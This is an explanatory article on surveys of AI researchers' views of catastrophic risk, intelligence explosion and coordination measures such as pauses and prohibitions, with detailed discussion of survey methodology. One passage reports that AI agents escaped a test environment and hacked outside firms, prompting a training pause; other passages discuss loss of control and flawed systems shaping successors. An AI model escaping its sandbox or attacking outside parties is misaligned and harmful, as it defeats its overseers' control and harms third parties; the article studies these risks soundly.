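# How people in the AI industry view catastrophic risk and global coordination

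## The people surveyed, the kinds of evidence, and the measures at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, by training software with huge amounts of data and computing power. The few that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier companies. Some of their employees, and some academics, think that AI could one day kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Many of them also want companies and governments to act together on the danger, because a company that holds back alone may only lose its place to a rival.

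Evidence about these views comes from surveys, interviews, open letters and the companies' own behaviour. The best-known recent example is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by company employees. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on it the day after its release. News stories often present all of this evidence as what "AI experts" or "insiders" believe. In the broad sense, an insider is anyone whose work is building or researching AI. This includes both a doctoral student who trains models to read X-rays and the chief executive of OpenAI, and there is little reason to expect them to give the same answer.

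### Five groups that headlines merge

Conference authors are the easiest to reach, because their papers carry names and often email addresses. Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in one year at any of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Most such authors do not work at a frontier company. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a broader group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), including scientists from other fields who only apply AI, and 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

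Frontier staff are the employees of frontier companies, in any role. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts five companies as frontier, the four above plus xAI. The 25 people interviewed for it included seven current and four former researchers from those companies.

"Industry" is a poor proxy for this group because it also includes people such as engineers who tune recommendations for a retailer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and the roughly 18 industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much. But in interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025, the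 frontier staff took runaway AI progress seriously, while the academics doubted it.

Company leaders are literally frontier staff, but they speak for their organisations. They decide which models to train and when to release them, and their public remarks reach investors and regulators as well as colleagues.

AI safety specialists study how to keep advanced systems under human control. Some work at frontier companies and others at universities or nonprofits, so they overlap with the other groups. In Field's survey, they disagreed far more strongly than any other group with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the survey included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme.

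Outside policy experts work on the law, economics or diplomacy of AI but do not build it. They often publish with people who do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including several policy researchers, a moral philosopher, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist. The headline "AI experts warn" would be accurate for this paper but would not show what any one group thinks.

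### Why their answers may differ

Frontier staff see models before the public does. A former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember how the objections sceptics raised two and four years earlier failed. By contrast, O'Donovan and colleagues draw on an older idea from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. Field found that respondents who knew less of the safety literature worried less, but the correlations were weak, and they don't establish whether reading it makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read it.

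Self-selection also shapes opinion among frontier AI staff. Interviewees at the companies described "deep believers" leaving academia to join them. People who think AI is mostly hype have little reason to apply, and those who think building it is unforgivable will stay away or quit. The staff who remain are therefore people who expect powerful AI and can accept building it.

People in the AI industry have financial reasons both to emphasise catastrophic risk and to oppose limits on the industry. Sceptical interviewees pointed out that frontier companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do, and a warning that a product might end civilisation also implies that the product is powerful. A slowdown could also cost employees a great deal of money. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that OpenAI and Anthropic employees, many of whom would soon be worth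 tens of millions of dollars or more, were looking for ways to give money away. Employees who ask for limits on the industry are arguing against their own financial interest, which is some reason to believe they are sincere.

Fear of reprisal affects both academics, who risk their standing, and industry employees, who risk their jobs. One doctoral student said that colleagues might deride anyone who raised an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot", and a frontier researcher thought such talk could lose a university group its funding. A copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier*, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on the statement's first day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names, though some of them may simply value privacy. The worry is common enough to have reached lawmakers. The expert report behind California's 2025 AI law recommended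 protections for whistleblowers, employees who disclose illegal or unethical conduct, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

### Catastrophe, extinction and automated AI research

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, but people who use the phrase set very different thresholds for it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a low one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the public, has separate questions about a "major harm event" and a global catastrophe.

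| Who set the threshold | What counts |
|---|---|
| California Legislature | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years |
| Grace and colleagues | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" |

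Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, over ten million times the death toll in the row above. Estimates vary with the threshold. The median expert on the institute's panel gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and the larger one 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress.

Extinction risk is narrower. It is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The best-known survey questions do not measure it separately. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so a respondent who has in mind everyone dying and one who has in mind humans surviving as powerless dependants can both answer 10%. Survival as powerless dependants is an extreme case of loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

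Automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, means AI systems designing and training their successors. It comes in degrees. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%.

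The worry is that this loop could reinforce itself, because better AI amounts to more and faster researchers, who then produce better AI. But good ideas also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort, which matters once AI does all of the research. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, from limited data. If those values held and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, which is the "intelligence explosion" of their title. A shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this. If it did happen, governments and the public would have far less time to adapt, and fewer humans would be in a position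 to notice a flawed system shaping its successor. A company or state with a modest lead might also become too powerful for any check to restrain.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A probability question yields a number that is easy to quote and to over-interpret. The answers can show that many researchers do not rule out disaster, but not how likely disaster is, since, as Grace and colleagues stress, being skilled at AI research does not make someone skilled at forecasting. The results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median of about 50% from a self-selected Harvard audience, compared with 5% when Grace and colleagues put a nearly identical question to conference authors. The wording can also affect who takes part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas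 Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, read the questions and declined to participate because he thought they presumed an existential threat.

To avoid that problem, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The answers show what comes first in people's minds, in their own words, but not how worried they are about whatever comes second. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but regards a wave of AI fraud as certain may well write "fraud".

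Interviews can capture reasons and conditions that tick-box questions miss. Field and colleagues asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Several interviewees who doubted the idea wanted mandatory reporting instead. But interviews are a poor way to measure how common a view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited to this study agreed to talk, and the selection was not random.

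A signature on a public statement may put the signatory's career at risk, but it is evidence only that they accept what the statement says, and of very little else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" do not agree with one another. The absence of a signature is even harder to interpret. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passed on a rough count that put the first day's signatories at 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other 96% include people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign and people who had not read the email about it.

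Answers to a policy question depend heavily on the conditions it sets. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt work when tests reveal dangerous abilities, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The word "sufficiently" makes that statement hard to disagree with. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. That instruction removes the rivalry between companies, which is the main obstacle to slowing down, so an answer of "slower" doesn't show whether a respondent would want one company to slow down alone.

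Acting on a belief takes more commitment than stating it in an answer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside firms. But a company's conduct reflects the pressures on it as well as its leaders' beliefs. Leaders who fear extinction can keep training models because their rivals do, and a pause can be meant only to fix a security hole.

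### The measures, from least to most demanding

A coordination measure is a specific step that several companies or states would take together. Six kinds come up again and again.

1. Calling the risk a priority. In May 2023 many prominent AI figures signed a single sentence, which Field quotes, ranking extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". It obliges nobody to do anything.
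2. Building tools for verification, that is, ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. The July 2026 signatories asked for tools of this general sort. Developing them costs research money, and everyone stays free to leave them unused.
3. Transparency and shared testing. Here companies have to hand something over. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and auditors on how far AI has taken over research, and possibly outside evaluations before a company puts a new system to work internally.
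4. A conditional slowdown, in which each company limits its pace provided that its rivals do the same. Willingness on those terms is conditional support. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes a company post in favour of a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause new frontier models. The general word for limiting speed without necessarily stopping is pacing.
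5. A pause, a temporary halt to training or developing more capable models.
6. A prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* gives the text of an October 2025 open letter that calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability across the board.

The order is rough, because a pause on all frontier training would stop work that companies are doing now, while the prohibition in the 2025 letter would not affect weaker systems. The prohibition is more demanding because it would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it, whereas a pause is temporary from the outset.

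### One invented respondent

Suppose that Ruth trains models at a frontier company and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% if nothing changes. She thinks that is high enough to make the risk a global priority, so she signs the one-sentence statement. She also wants verification tools and outside testing. She thinks the risk would stay at 5% if her company paused alone, because its rivals would carry on, but would fall to 3% if all the main companies kept to a slowdown.

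A prohibition would lower the risk further, to 2%, if it held. Ruth gives it a one in four chance of holding. If it failed, she expects the research to move into secret state projects, with a risk of 7%. Her expected risk under a prohibition is therefore 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 7% = 5.75%, which is worse than doing nothing. She opposes it out of the same fear that made her sign. A colleague could share all her risk figures but prefer a prohibition to the slowdown because he thinks it more than 80% likely to hold, in which case they would disagree only about enforcement.

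Ruth also looks different in each kind of evidence. In a probability survey, she counts among the researchers who give catastrophe at least a 5% chance. When asked what worries her most, she writes "cyberattacks", which she regards as certain, so she isn't counted among those who named existential risk. In a poll on banning superintelligence, she counts as opposed. She also keeps her job, so her conduct looks much like that of a colleague who has no fears.

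## Surveys that ask how likely catastrophe is

Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, the same figure that news outlets reported in January 2024 as AI researchers' estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. That figure comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, where Katja Grace has led surveys of conference authors since 2016. These surveys have run longer than any others of their kind, and their questions have barely changed. AI Impacts has also published its methods in enough detail to trace the figure from the survey's mailing list to the news coverage.

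### How AI Impacts found its respondents

The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 (17%) took part. For 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to everyone it could find. It collected about 21,800 names from papers and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered.

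The team wanted people with no special interest in AI risk to take part as well, so its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered participants $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a pilot in which people offered money responded much more often than people who weren't. The team also sent at least four reminders.

To keep the survey short, most questions went to a random subset of participants. Two types of question mentioned extinction, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 97% of respondents answered some version of one type and 95% answered some version of the other. Some readers had seen the smaller totals for individual questions and wrongly concluded that most people skipped the questions about extinction.

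### What the surveys asked about extinction

In a question given to everyone, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

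Each person also got one of three direct questions, chosen at random, which did not include that assumption. All three asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they described the cause or the period differently.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
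| Long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control should get a probability no higher than the general question does. But its mean was 3.2 points higher, a gap more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

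The low mean in the first row is also odd. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence arrives should, if anything, raise estimates of disaster, yet the mean was little more than half that of the general question. One likely reason is that respondents to the first question had to divide a total of 100 among extinction and four other outcomes, while the direct questions asked for a single number.

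Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. So a person who writes "5%" may mean "small", and might write "0.01%" after seeing the odds of a fatal lightning strike.

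AI researchers work with numbers, so they may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. This is some evidence against the idea that practice with small probabilities would make the worry disappear, but people who are already worried also have more reason to think about the subject.

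### Why the median and the mean differ

Suppose that nine researchers answer the general question with 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is 15.9%. Four of the nine, or 44%, gave at least 10%. These figures are close to the real results of 5%, 16.2% and 47%.

In this example, two people's answers account for 110 of the 143 points. If the most worried researcher lowers her answer from 80% to 20%, the mean falls to 9.2%, but the median and the share giving at least 10% do not change. Unlike the median, the mean therefore depends heavily on how extreme the most worried people's answers are.

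Researchers disagree, so neither number describes what they think as a group. On the question everyone was asked, 58% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance and 38% gave them at least 10%, so only about one in five gave a figure from 5% up to 10%. Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

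The median can also stay the same while opinion changes, because people like round numbers and many of them answer exactly 5%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report, quotes a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes from the 2016 survey. The 2022 and 2023 medians were also 5%, but between those two years the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

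Answers to the general question about extinction do not show this apparent drop in worry. Their mean was 15.7% in 2022, when only 149 people answered, and 16.2% in 2023. Optimism declined over the longer period, with the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys, according to the journal version of the study by Grace and colleagues.

### How non-response could move the result

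Of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023, 85% did not take part. Whether that matters depends on why.

A survey's results can depend on who answers, even if the response rate and everyone's views stay the same. Suppose a survey goes to 100 researchers, of whom 20 would put the risk at 20% and 80 would put it at 1%. If 15% of each group responds, three worried and twelve unworried researchers answer, so the median is 1% and the mean is 4.8%. If nine worried and six unworried researchers answer instead, the response rate is still 15%, but the median is 20% and the mean is 12.4%.

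For this to happen, worried people would have to be six times as likely to respond as unworried ones. Grace and colleagues checked whether the sample was unbalanced by comparing 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of industry researchers makes the survey a less reliable guide to what AI companies' employees think, although industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. People in Asia also responded less often, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so a balanced sample might have given slightly higher estimates.

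Such a comparison can't detect the bias that matters most, because people with similar careers can have opposite views of AI risk. AI Impacts makes a better argument by looking separately at respondents who had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a little" (the topic had come up in a few conversations) or less. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median estimate was also 5%.

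That is good evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure. But the figure also carries less weight as expert opinion, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as the whole group.

Some people refuse because they dislike the survey itself. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested this might explain 10% of non-responses, though she thinks that figure is too high. If it were right, about 1,570 people would have refused because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the share who put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes at 10% or more would fall from 38% to 35%. The median would still be 5%.

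In a survey by AI Impacts, roughly 1,000 published AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if every non-respondent would have said zero, those researchers would make up nearly 6% of everyone the survey reached.

### Objections to the questions and the funding

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher expects this, and that once people accept the assumption, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. He is right that the headline figure, a "5% chance of extinction", is often reported without that condition. But his objection applies to only one of the four questions. The other three did not ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and their median answers were as high or higher.

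Dietterich also doubted that respondents had analysed the risks carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit properly. Grace largely accepts the first point. In the *FAQ* she calls the answers rough estimates and says they are a better reason for urgent, dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact figures. She defends the survey by saying that it refutes the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that governments have to guess at a technology's dangers whether they regulate it or leave it alone.

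Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when that AI would exist. He thinks such vague ideas draw attention away from current harms. Grace replied that different concerns "add together" as reasons to be careful. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

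This is a better answer to the complaint about distraction than to the one about mechanism. If a question doesn't specify a mechanism, one person who writes 10% may be thinking of an engineered virus and another of a slow loss of political power, and no one can check the reasoning behind either number. But specifying a mechanism would not necessarily have lowered the estimates, since the one question that named a cause, loss of control, received the highest ones.

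The third complaint is about funding. AI Impacts has received support from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, one of those funders, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias.

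Funding may well have influenced the choice of topic, but it is harder to see how it could have changed the answers, since the wording and the anonymised data are public. Grace and colleagues also list several surveys by other teams, which offer a further check. In a 2019 survey of 524 conference authors, by a largely different team, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These results suggest that a substantial minority of researchers take the danger seriously regardless of who runs the survey, though the median estimate can differ from 5%.

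Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the mailing list for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the email, as she had. The low response among highly cited authors supports this suspicion, though Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers.

### Newer estimates

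AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and has since published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In July 2025 Grace was still saying that the results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Even the latest answers are therefore about two years old, and the 2023 answers date from when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year.

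The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely a global AI catastrophe, one that kills more than 10% of humanity, would be in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
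|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The split is useful because people can disagree about how fast AI will improve, how dangerous powerful AI would be, or both, and a single probability combines the two questions. Someone who considers the two worlds equally likely, and ignores everything in between, would get about 6% by 2100 from these medians. Someone who agrees about the danger in each world but is 90% sure of slow progress would get 2.8%.

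In their written reasons, both optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident of that.

The institute's experts agreed fairly well on smaller disasters with its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major harm event by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Experts and forecasters have been much further apart on extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

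#### The Delphi study

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds. They answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see each other's answers and reasons and can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that arose only because people understood a question differently.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts who knew the area divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments add no new safeguards. "Dangerous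 capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest chance, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These numbers look far more frightening than the others, mainly because "catastrophic" means something much milder here. The threshold was more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide. An expert could also expect losses above $100 billion without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot showed that some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

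The figures are also means, so a few very worried experts can raise them, as in the example of the nine researchers. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They rated only risks within their own specialism, and someone who has spent years studying AI weapons may be especially alarmed by them. Some participants had volunteered through a public form.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because they are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk.

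#### AI safety leaders

The highest recent estimates from specialists come from a survey of people invited to a small summit on existential risk in February 2026. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

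The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end human control. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One said they would not count a future as disempowerment if AI systems were in charge but human preferences still had a major influence.

Most of these people work on preventing such a disaster, and few would have chosen that career if they thought the risk was negligible, so their answers can't show how common the worry is among people who build AI. They could still be right, and they have probably thought about the question for longer than almost anyone in the AI Impacts sample. But a self-selected group can also give a high estimate without special knowledge, as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did.

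Two results are easiest to compare when they cover the same outcome and period and use the same type of average. Few pairs of results in these surveys match on all three.

| Group | Question | Threshold | Horizon | Result | Reasonable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause it | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Harvard audience, to see the effect of who answers |
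| Harvard event audience | Nearly the same | The same | None | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% | Conference authors, with no horizon |
| Conference authors, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause it | The same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | AI safety leaders, loosely |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Chance of it from any cause | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Conference authors, with the 100-year horizon, loosely |
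| AI experts in a tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes it | Extinction only | By 2100 | Median 3% | Superforecasters in the same tournament: 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | The two scenarios with each other |
| The same experts | Chance of an AI-driven harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% | Superforecasters: 70%; public: 35% |
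| Delphi panel, 2025 | Chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks, without new safeguards | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similar | By September 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks | The same panel's answers with safeguards: five risks above 10% |

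## Surveys that ask what worries researchers most

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers to estimate the probability of outcomes described to them, and the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name a worry of their own, only 3% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. At first, the two results seem hard to reconcile.

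### Who answered the UCL survey

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people with papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, often before a journal accepts it, to take a survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, mostly from universities and research organisations. Karanam, the team member who did most of the coding, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the respondents worked in over 90 countries.

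The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the analysis used responses from 4.3%. AI Impacts compares a 4% rate for the UCL survey with 15% for its own. This is slightly unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% leaves out the roughly one-fifth of completed UCL surveys that the team excluded. The gap is still large when counting only people who reached the end, at 14% to 5.3%.

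AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team does not appear to have measured how non-respondents differed. With this many answers, chance alone would move a result of about 3% by roughly 0.6 points either way. Selective participation could move it much further, in an unknown direction.

The paper came out in March 2026, 20 months after respondents answered the survey. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, had presented the first results a year earlier.

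### Fifty kinds of worry

The open question about what one thing worried respondents most drew 3,718 answers. Karanam and her colleagues tried automated methods, then went back to reading and coding the answers by hand, which she says involved subjective judgment. They ended up with 50 categories, including one for "nothing". An answer could fall into up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%.

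| Category | What the coders put in it | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers or reducing employment | 7.1% |
| Bias | Unfair outcomes from AI systems | 4.5% |
| Privacy | AI exposing or exploiting private information | 4.0% |
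| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | No concern about AI | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

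With 50 categories and one worry per person, nearly every share is small. Only 4.0% of researchers named privacy, hardly more than named existential risk, but many of the other 96% probably care about privacy too. When the same survey gave researchers a list of possible harms, 65% expressed concern about companies using personal data without consent, and 77% about misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). The share for misinformation was about nine times as high on the list as on the open question.

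The categories also divide up the subject of AI catastrophe. One researcher feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. AI Impacts asks about exactly that in its extinction question, but the UCL coders filed it under disempowerment. Another wrote, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", and this went under safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks.)

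The codes for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12.0%. The share of people who most feared a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is probably lower, because some answers have two of these codes and some are about something milder, such as the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, the coders' example for alignment and control. The share lies between 3.4% and 12%, and Karanam herself writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

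Merging categories also raises the share for misuse. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, about twice the highest possible share for uncontrolled AI. Some of these respondents may also have had a catastrophe in mind, since fear of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would count as malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents said what kind of misuse they meant.

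### How 3% and 5% can describe the same people

Suppose that 100 invented researchers answer both surveys.

| Number of researchers | Chance they give an extremely bad outcome | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | Extinction |
| 35 | 15% | Malicious use or concentrated power |
| 20 | 5% | Misinformation or lost jobs |
| 42 | 1% | Hype, bias or privacy |

The 100 researchers give a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Fifty-eight give at least 5%, and 38 give at least 10%. These figures match what AI Impacts found in 2023 when it asked about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. But only three of the 100 would be counted under existential risk in the UCL survey.

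If governments then found a way to stop most malicious use, the 35 researchers in the second row might start to worry most about extinction. The UCL share would rise from 3% to 38%, even if no one had changed their estimate of the chance of extinction. If, instead, everyone outside the first row gave extinction no chance, the share would still be 3%. A 3% share is therefore compatible with almost any estimates from the other 97.

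Researchers do combine these views. In Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), the journal version of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people set its goals badly ranked seventh for extreme concern, behind biased systems and economic inequality. These respondents were part of the sample that produced the 5% median.

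Answers are not much less scattered when people can choose more than one worry. Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 members of their Delphi panel to pick three of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. Dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, got 21.6%, slightly less than disinformation.

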